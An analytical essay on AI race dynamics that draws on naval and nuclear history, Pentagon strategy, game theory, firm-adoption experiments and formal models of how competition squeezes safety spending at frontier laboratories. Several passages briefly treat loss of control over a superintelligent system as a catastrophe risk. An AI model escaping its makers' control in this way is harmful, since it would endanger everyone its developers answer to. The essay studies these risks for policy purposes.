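The battleship HMS *Dreadnought* shows how an innovation can reduce the leader's advantage. The Royal Navy completed it in December 1906. It had ten 12-inch guns, compared with four on earlier battleships, and was about three knots faster. Britain had about twice as many of the older battleships as Germany, but the new ship made them much less valuable, so Germany could compete for the lead in the new type almost from the beginning. Germany started building its first dreadnought in 1907. Britain spent heavily to stay ahead, and by 1914 it had only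 about three dreadnoughts for every two German ones.

Holding back would probably not have saved Britain's old lead. The United States had authorised two similar ships, and Japan had begun one, before Britain started work on *Dreadnought*. The fifth condition therefore held, since other navies were moving towards such ships anyway. By building quickly, Britain at least got the first one, while Germany had to widen the Kiel Canal before its new ships could use it. The United States could face the same choice over cheap autonomous drones. If it proves that they can sink large warships, its carrier fleet will lose more value than anyone else's, but it gains nothing by waiting if China is developing such drones regardless.

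### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

In January 2026 the Pentagon published its third AI-acceleration strategy in four years, a six-page document with seven "pace-setting projects", according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes it as calling the change "a race" in which the United States must build on its existing lead. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told commanders that "speed wins" and to treat adoption rates as "decisive variables". His most contested claim, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably an AI system does what people intend.

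Hegseth also said in a speech that the department would treat obstacles in testing, data sharing and contracting as "operational risks". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he set up a team that can waive any requirement not set by law.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that this approach measures success by how fast the forces adopt technology rather than how well it works. Arbel and Tokson fear that commanders in a hurry will hand too many decisions to machines. Kahl is more comfortable with autonomy. He accepts, for example, an American missile that can circle until an enemy radar switches on and then attack it without further orders, because people have good reason to trust the missile's sensor. But an army builds that kind of trust through testing, which Hegseth listed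 among the barriers.

Whether haste is worth the risk depends largely on how soon a war is likely. Suppose a targeting system needs three months of tests, there is a 20% chance that it has a serious fault, and the chance of war is 4% a year. If the army waits for the tests, there is a 1% chance that it will have to fight without the system. If it skips them, there is about a 4% chance that it will fight with a faulty one in the next five years, unless somebody finds the fault in peacetime. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the army should run the tests. But Ukraine's soldiers are already fighting, so a crude drone today may be worth more to them than a reliable one in three months.

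Hegseth's claim is therefore reasonable for an army that is at war or expects to be within months. It is also reasonable for much of the Pentagon's office work, where mistakes, such as an error in a budget summary, are easy to correct. It is weakest for weapons in peacetime, particularly when the country adopting them is already ahead.

### Kahl's case against a single finish line

Kahl wants the United States to compete with China but thinks it is a mistake to look for one winner. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, which he wrote with Mitre, describes five contests. The two countries compete to build the best models, to use AI in their armed forces and intelligence agencies, to spread it through their economies, and to supply it to the rest of the world. The fifth contest is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which Kahl and Mitre say both countries should avoid.

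A country can lead in one of these and trail in another. The United States has the best models, but in 2024 it installed about 35,000 industrial robots while China installed about 300,000. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Kahl predicts an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which American companies lead in advanced AI services while Chinese companies put AI into factories and machines and sell cheaper, slightly weaker models abroad. He says the difference between the best American and Chinese models is already marginal for drafting text or writing routine code.

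A supporter of racing could reply that the contests are linked. If AI soon does most scientific research, the country with the best models could also design the best robots, drones and ships, and win every contest. Kahl answers that someone still has to build them. A new missile design is of little use without a factory, and China has far more industrial capacity. This answer is persuasive for the next few years, but it would be less so if AI learned to build and run factories quickly, as Davidson's scenario assumes.

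Even a large advantage might not let one country dominate another. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to impose its will. Even if AI could in theory give a country world domination, he cautions, the United States might not achieve this soon enough to justify the effort, and racing might no longer be its best option after China reacted. He warns that if both countries race and neither gains a decisive advantage, they could end up in a standoff like that of the Cold War, but with more destructive weapons.

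Kahl does not expect either government to agree to slow down. Limits on a technology that is in everything would be hard to verify, unlike limits on bombers, which inspectors can count on a runway. He also sees no need to speed up because of China. He calls the idea that Huawei is about to catch up with Nvidia "ridiculous" and thinks the American lead in chips gives the country some time.

### What follows for businesses, armies and laboratories

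An insurer that buys a chatbot does not speed up AI research, so the possibility that a lead will grow by itself gives it no reason to hurry. Its subscription does help pay for the developer's chips, but a customer in São Paulo contributes just as much as one in Ohio. The national security argument is stronger for manufacturing. A country that has automated its factories can produce more drones and missiles in a long war, which is why Kahl worries about China's robots.

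Armies have the strongest case for adopting AI quickly when an enemy could exploit a gap before they had time to close it. For example, if a rival's new model can find flaws in the software that runs a power grid, the defenders may have only weeks to repair them, and waiting a year for a cheaper tool would make no sense. Repairing one's own software also alarms other countries less than building new weapons does.

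The argument fits frontier laboratories best, since a lead of a few months can become a large difference in capability. But a lead is valuable only if the laboratory can keep it. An American laboratory that is six months ahead might spend one month protecting its models and methods from theft. With capability doubling every 3.6 months, the delay would reduce its advantage from a factor of 3.2 to 2.6, whereas a successful theft could eliminate it. If each month of lead is equally valuable, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing the whole lead by more than about one in six.

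## How fear of falling behind can create the race it describes

An American laboratory that hurries to protect a six-month lead assumes its rivals will keep the same pace whether or not it hurries. This is the fifth condition, which the decision rule takes for granted. Game theory can test this assumption because it lets each side's best choice depend on what that side expects the other to do.

### When beliefs decide the outcome

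Suppose two countries each choose between racing to build more powerful AI and holding back. The table shows what your country gets, and the other country's payoffs mirror yours.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 4 | 0 |
| You race | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game. You prefer restraint if you expect the rival to hold back, and racing if you don't. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so restraint is better only if p is above two thirds.

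At first you put p, the probability that your rival shows restraint, at 0.8, so restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. Then a minister in the other country gives a speech about winning, and you lower your estimate to 0.6. Restraint is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so you race. The rival may have changed nothing except its language, but once it sees you racing, it does better to race as well. You both end up with 2 instead of 4, and the minister can cite your programme as evidence that the race already existed.

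If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for every possible value of p. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between the two firms that each adopt AI whatever the other does. Beliefs about what the other side will do no longer affect the choice, so a reassuring speech that could have prevented the race in the first game can't prevent it here.

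However, this assumes that the rival cannot see your choice and respond. Suppose the rival would hold back with probability 0.8 if you did, but only 0.1 if you raced. Even with a payoff of 5 for racing alone, restraint then has an expected payoff of 3.2, compared with 2.3 for racing. A prisoner's dilemma can therefore also end in restraint if each side can watch the other and respond.

### Which game applies to superintelligence

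The central dispute is whether a country would race even if it were certain that no other country would. It would if being the sole leader meant lasting dominance at little risk, but not if it might lose control of the technology or provoke an attack by building it. Two people who agree about China can therefore disagree about diplomacy because one of them thinks the technology is more dangerous.

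In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the belief, held by supporters of racing, that the first country to build such a system would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, China would have a reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. A system that could overpower the Chinese armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to carry out a coup. A government that believed all this would prefer that nobody built superintelligence.

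Under their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. Even inspections that are far from perfect could give it that much confidence. But the result depends heavily on the payoffs. A government that felt sure of controlling superintelligence might value racing alone at 12, and then no assurance that China would hold back would persuade it to do the same.

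Even a government that fears the technology may race if it trusts its rival too little. Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider both outcomes equally bad, they will build it. If an agreement with inspections cut the chance of China building it to 5%, they would hold off.

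*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues the opposite, that the advantage of being first turns a stalemate into a race. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. That fear alone doesn't make a race unavoidable, because two governments racing only out of fear would both stop if each could be sure the other would. The article's argument therefore depends on its stronger claim that the winner's advantage is almost unlimited, which assumes that the winner survives its own unsafe system.

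Leaders' statements about their aims may matter more than their statements about their rivals. "We must race because China will" implies that the United States would hold back if China did, as in an assurance game. The White House's goal of "global dominance" suggests that the United States would race even if China stood still. So does a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, quoted by Katzke and Futerman, for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese official who takes these statements at face value has good reason to think American restraint less likely.

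Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could verify restraint because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. They concede that verification would be harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or use much less computing power. That possibility matters more now, because METR found that faster growth in computing power did not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. Katzke and Futerman also don't expect arms control to work for AI in general, because its civilian and military uses are almost impossible to tell apart, so their argument is not a reason for a hospital or an army to delay ordinary adoption.

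### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviets announced a successful test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, a few weeks later. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter (1975), reports that the agency's analysts accepted his claim as fact.

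That August, a panel of engineers and officers advising the CIA noted that the Soviets had carried out only 15 tests since its last meeting, not the 20 to 30 it had expected. It concluded that they were moving at a "deliberate" pace. The intelligence agencies dropped the idea of a Soviet crash programme, but in February 1960 they still forecast a large force. The table compares their forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had.

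| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

In the month of the forecast, the head of the CIA's missile branch reported that nobody had yet identified a Soviet launch site. The United States had about 40 ICBMs in 1961, ten times as many as the Soviet Union, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). The Soviets had decided to deploy only a few of their first, cumbersome missiles and wait for a better model.

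Fear of falling behind persisted after better intelligence had lowered the estimate of Soviet missile strength. The new estimate of September 1961, in the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, though the Air Force's intelligence chief insisted on about 50. The agencies also still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred as soon as practicable. In December 1962, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, advised President Kennedy to take the number of strategic weapons the country needed, "double it and buy it", according to the conversation printed in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). By the time of McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), the United States had 1,000 land-based Minuteman launchers and 656 missile launchers on submarines.

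In that speech McNamara blamed the arms race on an "action-reaction phenomenon", in which each side's build-up triggers the other's. Harold Brown, a later defence secretary whom Arms Control Wonk also quotes, thought the Soviets added weapons whether the United States was speeding up or slowing down. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American defence think tank, likewise argues that the United States was never the main cause of such a cycle.

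The dates give Brown some support. American analysts had identified 18 Soviet ICBM complexes by late 1963, and the Soviets had begun all of them before December 1961, according to an estimate published by the US State Department. The complexes cannot have been a response to McNamara's advice to double the American force, though they may have been a response to earlier American missiles. The US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) found that the Soviets would not accept inferiority but were not trying to match American numbers. The missile gap is therefore good evidence that a false belief can lead a country to speed up, but weaker evidence that its rival then speeds up in response.

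### The atomic bomb after Germany dropped out

American scientists' fear of a German atomic bomb peaked in mid-1942. In *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, Wellerstein (2015) quotes a memo from that June in which the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme. He correctly assumed that German scientists knew what the Americans knew, but he also assumed that they would reach the same decision. Instead, Germany's leaders decided that same month against an all-out effort because they thought a bomb would arrive too late to affect the war.

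The British concluded by the end of 1943 that the German nuclear programme was making no real progress, and told the Americans. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he could not rely on this while there was any definite possibility that it was wrong. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the country was "probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November the scientist leading an investigation in liberated Europe found that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. The project continued, and the United States dropped its bombs on Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme.

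Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the atomic bomb project only to deter the Germans, and he resigned when he learned that they had given up on building a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that the most common reason other scientists stayed was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, had said over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

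The Bulletin accepts that the scientists were right to start in 1942, given how little they knew. If Hitler had been the only leader with a bomb, the harm would have been so great that even a modest chance of it justified the expense. Groves's reasoning in 1944 is harder to defend. If any remaining possibility of a German bomb was reason enough to continue, then almost no evidence about Germany could have stopped the work, and the race no longer explained why it continued.

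American fear of a German bomb helped start a race with the Soviet Union. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, sooner than it otherwise could have. The fear did not cause a race with Germany, because the Germans doubted that anyone could build a bomb in time.

### Critics of race language

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the dangers of describing AI development as a race from the dangers of an actual race. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. They also consider what AI researchers could do about these risks, and look for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

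In a passage from "The Most Dangerous Fiction" reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the idea of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and to a significant extent remains one. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but almost everyone promoting the stronger versions of the story is in the West. Many of them benefit from it through investment or looser regulation, as the history of AI lobbying also suggests. The race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies.

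If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are mostly racing each other, they would still have commercial reasons to hurry after Washington and Beijing had made peace, so talking differently about China may not be enough to slow them. But the story of a foreign rival may make it harder for the government to restrain all of them at once.

Belief in a Chinese threat does seem to have influenced American policy. *The three main doctrines* also quotes journalists briefed by President Biden's senior officials. The journalists reported that the officials privately described every move as calculated to keep China from winning. This shows how the American side thought, but calling the race a fiction requires evidence about the Chinese side as well. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the lobbying research that Transformer summarised, so agreement between the two sources is not independent confirmation.

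### Would China compete anyway?

The usual reply to these critics is that China would compete whatever Americans said. China clearly does compete in AI, but the reply justifies a race only if China would make much the same decisions even if the United States slowed down. Whether it would may differ for adoption, chips and superintelligence.

China's adoption policy seems largely independent of American talk of a race. Premier Li Qiang announced the AI Plus initiative in March 2024, sixteen months before the White House published "Winning the Race". China's ageing population and its need to modernise its economy give it reasons to adopt AI whatever American officials say.

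China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 appeared two months after AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go, and nine months after the Obama White House published its own AI plans. The Chinese plan calls AI a new focus of international competition and notes that other countries have made it a national strategy. American achievements probably influenced Chinese leaders, but American fear did not start the competition, since most American warnings about a race with China came later.

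US export controls probably made China's existing aim of building up its own chip industry more urgent. China set up a state investment fund for the industry in 2014, eight years before the United States broadly restricted sales of advanced AI chips. In 2024 it added a third round of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two combined. The controls may have slowed Chinese AI laboratories while speeding up Chinese chipmaking.

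The case that China is racing to superintelligence is much weaker. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of such a race. Beijing could be keeping its plans quiet, but a very large project would be hard to hide. Under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, joining the race makes sense only if you are about 89% sure that China is racing, and public evidence doesn't justify that confidence. Under the payoffs in the first example, being more than one-third sure is enough, so two people can read the same evidence about China and recommend opposite policies.

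### Why firms copy each other

Firms can start a race to adopt a technology even when none of them knows whether it will be profitable. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), Scharfstein and Stein explained this by managers' concern for their reputations. A manager who doubts an AI project can refuse it, but if rivals' projects succeed, she alone looks foolish. If she invests too and all the projects fail, her employer is more likely to blame bad luck, because capable managers elsewhere made the same choice. She may therefore invest against her own judgement to protect her career, even if that hurts the company.

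Abrahamson and Rosenkopf's *Institutional and Competitive Bandwagons* (1993) is about organisations that are unsure what an innovation is worth. In a simplified version of their model, a firm adopts if

I + A × P > 0

where I is the firm's own estimate of its profit from adopting, P is the share of firms that have already adopted, and A measures how ambiguous the profit is. The less a firm trusts its own estimate, the more it relies on what others do.

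Suppose one of ten firms expects to gain $1 million from an AI system, and the others expect to lose $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $9 million. If A is $12 million, the first firm's adoption raises P to 0.1 and adds $1.2 million to every other firm's assessment, so the firm that expected to lose $1 million also adopts. The second adoption raises that amount to $2.4 million, so the next firm adopts, and the process continues until all ten have adopted, even though they initially expected to lose an average of $4.4 million. If A is only $8 million, the first adoption adds $0.8 million and no other firm follows.

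Copying can be sensible, because a competitor may know something you don't. But the tenth firm learns little from the other nine if eight of them were copying too.

### What happened when firms learned about their rivals

*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that Harvard D3 summarised, which used a Bank of Italy survey of about 3,000 firms to measure how firms respond to each other. Each firm guessed what share of its competitors had adopted advanced technologies, and a random half were then told the actual adoption rates for firms of their size and sector. Most of the guesses were far too low.

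The information raised the share of competitors that firms expected to be using such technologies by 2027 from 19.3% to 27.4%. The share of firms planning to use robots rose from 37.6% to 44.3%. The share planning to use predictive AI rose by 2.1 points and the share planning to use generative AI fell by 0.2 points, but neither change was statistically significant. These estimates were imprecise and could not rule out increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 points for generative AI. Many firms were already planning to use AI, and those already using it were often still experimenting, so their example may have seemed less worth following.

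For robots, each extra percentage point of expected adoption by competitors made a firm 0.704 points more likely to plan to adopt. If every firm noticed its competitors' moves and responded at this rate, competition would amplify an initial rise of one point to 1/(1 − 0.704), or about 3.4 points, where it would stop. The real effect is probably smaller, since firms gave the new information only about a quarter of the weight when forming their expectations.

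A later experiment suggests that firms' AI plans depend partly on what their rivals do. In late 2025, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, in *Innovation without borders?*, gave similar information to half of 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries. Firms that received it planned to spend 10.13% of their investment on AI over the next year, compared with 8.33% for the others. They responded to what they learned about firms in their own country. Information about firms in Germany, France and Italy, the three largest EU economies, had no significant effect of its own. Telling Portuguese firms that Germany is pulling ahead may therefore influence them less than telling them what other Portuguese firms are buying.

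Neither experiment fully separates the fear of falling behind from the discovery that a technology may be useful. In the twelve-country study, firms responded more strongly where the domestic market was less concentrated, which suggests they were reacting to competition. But firms in highly concentrated markets also responded in Italy, where learning seems a more likely explanation. Both studies measured plans, which firms don't always carry out.

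In both experiments, most firms underestimated their rivals, whereas American officials overestimated theirs during the missile gap. Accurate information therefore made the firms hurry more. But the firms learned only how many competitors had adopted AI, not how much those competitors had gained. A firm that really is behind may still be wrong to worry, because the average adopter has gained little so far.

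### Signs that a fear is justified

No single sign can show whether a rival's threat is real or a response to your own behaviour, but several things are worth checking.

- Look at the dates. If the rival's programme began before yours, and before anyone warned about it, your actions probably did not cause it. AI Plus passes this test as a Chinese adoption programme.
- Ask what people have actually seen. Launch sites and data centres are better evidence than a leader's boast or a forecast of what a rival could build. The Bulletin cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can easily fake advances in AI and draw others into costly attempts to match them.
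- See whether the estimate falls when the evidence falls short. The CIA's panel lowered its view of the Soviet programme after counting fewer tests than it expected.
- Check who made the estimate. The US Air Force, which stood to receive more missiles, gave the highest forecasts of Soviet strength for 1962 and 1963, while the Army and Navy favoured the low end. McNamara recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he learned only later that the Air Force and the CIA had separate estimates.
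- Watch what happens when the rival drops out. If the work continues at full speed, as the Manhattan Project did, its supporters have other reasons for it and should have to defend those.
- Where a short pause is cheap and visible, try one. A rival that slows down too was probably responding to you. One that speeds up may have been waiting for its chance.
- A firm should look at its lost orders before it looks at adoption figures. If customers are leaving for competitors that use AI to charge less or deliver sooner, the threat is real, even if only two competitors have adopted it.

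## How models of competition predict safety spending

Between the extremes of racing and holding back, a frontier laboratory decides how much money, computing power and time to spend on making its systems less likely to cause harm. Most models of how competition affects that decision start from a trade-off between safety and speed. For example, chips being used to test one AI system for dangerous behaviour can't train the next one. The prize goes mainly to the fastest laboratory, while a catastrophe would harm them all.

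Suppose three laboratories each have $90 billion to lose in a disaster, and one of them will win a market worth $60 billion. If a laboratory skips a safety test, it raises the risk of disaster by one percentage point and its own chance of winning by two. On average it loses $0.9 billion and gains $1.2 billion, so it skips the test. That decision loses the three laboratories $2.7 billion on average and gains them nothing as a group, because one of them would have won the market anyway. The laboratory would run the test if it counted its rivals' losses as well as its own, or if speed did not improve its chance of winning.

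### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

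A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures hostility. At 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε (epsilon), its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so the cut gains it ε × s × e/μ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

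s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the result is above 1.

With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. If skill matters more (μ = 2), two hostile teams take full precautions, because cutting corners would rarely change who wins.

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The table gives the risk of disaster with μ at 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

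| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety level below the leader's by more than the lead, which makes its own AI less likely to work. Overtaking isn't worth that risk as long as the leader's safety level is no higher than its lead divided by e, the level of hostility between the teams. At full hostility (e = 1), this limit equals the lead, so a leader that is 0.1 ahead can choose a safety level of only 0.1, while one that is 0.8 ahead can choose 0.8.

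In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the first column was close to reality because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Laboratories can now test each other's models on the day of release, so the last column is probably closer to reality, except for unreleased models.

More teams usually mean more risk. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters enough, adding teams lowers the risk because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win. When μ is 4 and e is 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

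### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an article by her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

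*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that firms will race however large the catastrophe might be. Suppose that somebody is certain to build AGI, that it has a 20% chance of causing a disaster whoever builds it, and that you would lose D in a disaster. If a successful AGI is worth 100 to its builder, building it yourself is worth 80 − 0.2D on average and letting a rival build it is worth −0.2D, so building it yourself is better by 80, whatever the size of D.

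*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gets this result because the risk of catastrophe is the same whether or not you hold back, so it cancels out of the comparison. It would not cancel out if holding back made catastrophe even slightly less likely. If holding back lowered the risk from 20% to 15%, it would be the better choice whenever D was above 1,600. The argument therefore depends on the fifth condition, which here means that neither the rival's pace nor its carelessness depends on yours.

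### Gan's model of three laboratories

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses a quantitative model to study a race between three AI laboratories. The race takes place during a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. The model fixes safety's share at 5%, so each laboratory chooses only how fast to develop.

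Going slower can reduce the danger because safety knowledge builds up over time. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. But each extra month is also another month with dangerous systems in use. In the model, a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, every laboratory keeps its ordinary business, and one of them also wins a prize worth half the industry's total value. Arriving early improves the odds of winning the prize, but a laboratory one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other still wins only 55% of the time.

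When the three laboratories race, each puts half its computing power into capability research. The takeoff lasts 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If they instead follow a common rule that sets the same research share for all three to maximise their joint value, the share falls to 0.06%, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the probability of catastrophe falls to 5.8%. If the rule can delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the probability falls only to 47%. These rules are best for the laboratories but not necessarily for the public, because they leave out customers' benefits and everyone else's losses.

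Requiring more safety research lowers the probability less than slowing down does. If every laboratory has to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, the three respond by racing faster, and the probability falls only to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed to this requirement lowers it to 4.1%.

### Separating the contest from the shared risk

Gan's laboratories race for two reasons. They compete for a prize that rewards arriving before their rivals, and each laboratory counts only its own third of the harm its speed might do, which Gan calls the hazard externality.

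The size of each force shows up in how a laboratory values one month. Finishing a month earlier is worth 0.25% to it because income arrives sooner, and another 2.5% because its odds of winning improve, or 2.75% in all. Since it counts only a third of the extra danger, it speeds up until the last month it saves adds three times as much danger, about 8.3%. (This figure is an addition to the total hazard, H, over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718, so a total of 1.39 gives 75%.)

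A rule that applies to all the laboratories removes both forces. As a group, they gain nothing from racing, because one of them will win at any speed, and they bear all the danger. They therefore accept another month's delay if it reduces the total hazard by as little as 0.25%. The table shows what happens when only one force is removed.

| Case | Cut in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
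|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, with both forces | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with neither force | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the possible improvement. Removing the externality first lowers the probability to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the improvement. The average of the two is 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other, as in the example of the skipped test, where removing either one was enough to change the decision. Quoting only the 91% as the contest's contribution would therefore be misleading.

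Gan describes one way to remove both forces without a rule on the speed of development. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead of the others, because each advance would benefit the whole industry. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read the findings too.

### When only one laboratory slows down

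Suppose only one laboratory adopts the 0.06% research share. Its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, since each now has a better chance of winning and less to gain from going faster. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the improvement that the same limit would bring if it applied to all three. The first laboratory has removed nearly all the danger from its own work, but either of the others can still cause a catastrophe.

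Milder restraint is no more effective. If one laboratory cuts its research share to 10%, the probability falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three make the same cut. A voluntary agreement would not hold in the model, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, will not slow the race.

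UChicago Harris gives a more hopeful account of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a firm that convincingly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all can end up better off. Both this model and Gan's predict that rivals slow down after a large cut, but Gan finds that they could speed up after a small one if the prize is small compared with their ordinary business.

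### How far to trust Gan's figures

Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 75% is not an estimate of the real danger. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The contest then accounts for 44% of the improvement on average, so the externality becomes the larger factor.

Gan also had no direct measurement of how strongly an early arrival improves a laboratory's odds. Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share, which guaranteed a strong contest. If the contest were half as strong, the racing laboratories would put in about 8% and the probability would be 49%. If it were twice as strong, they would put in 95%, the most the model allows, and the probability would be 81%.

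When takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest in the model makes laboratories choose 50%. This is a problem because the median forecasts Gan cites for the takeoff period run from 9 to 18 months. If the strength stays at its original value, laboratories facing a nine-month takeoff choose 95%. The model's failure to fit short takeoffs therefore doesn't suggest that laboratories would be more careful in them.

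The benefit of delay also depends on safety research making steady progress regardless of the quality of the models available to study. If researchers learned nothing during a delay, going slower would only lengthen the exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow the laboratories down. Supporters of racing who say that safety research needs more capable models dispute this assumption, but they can still accept that competition speeds up development.

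### When restraint can last

In Gan's model, each laboratory takes its rivals' research shares into account when choosing its own, but it keeps that share for the whole takeoff period and can't change speed when a rival does. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have published two models in which firms can adjust partway through. In the first, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance until each decides to stop for good, and only further advances are dangerous. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where a firm would stop even if it thought its rival was not advancing.

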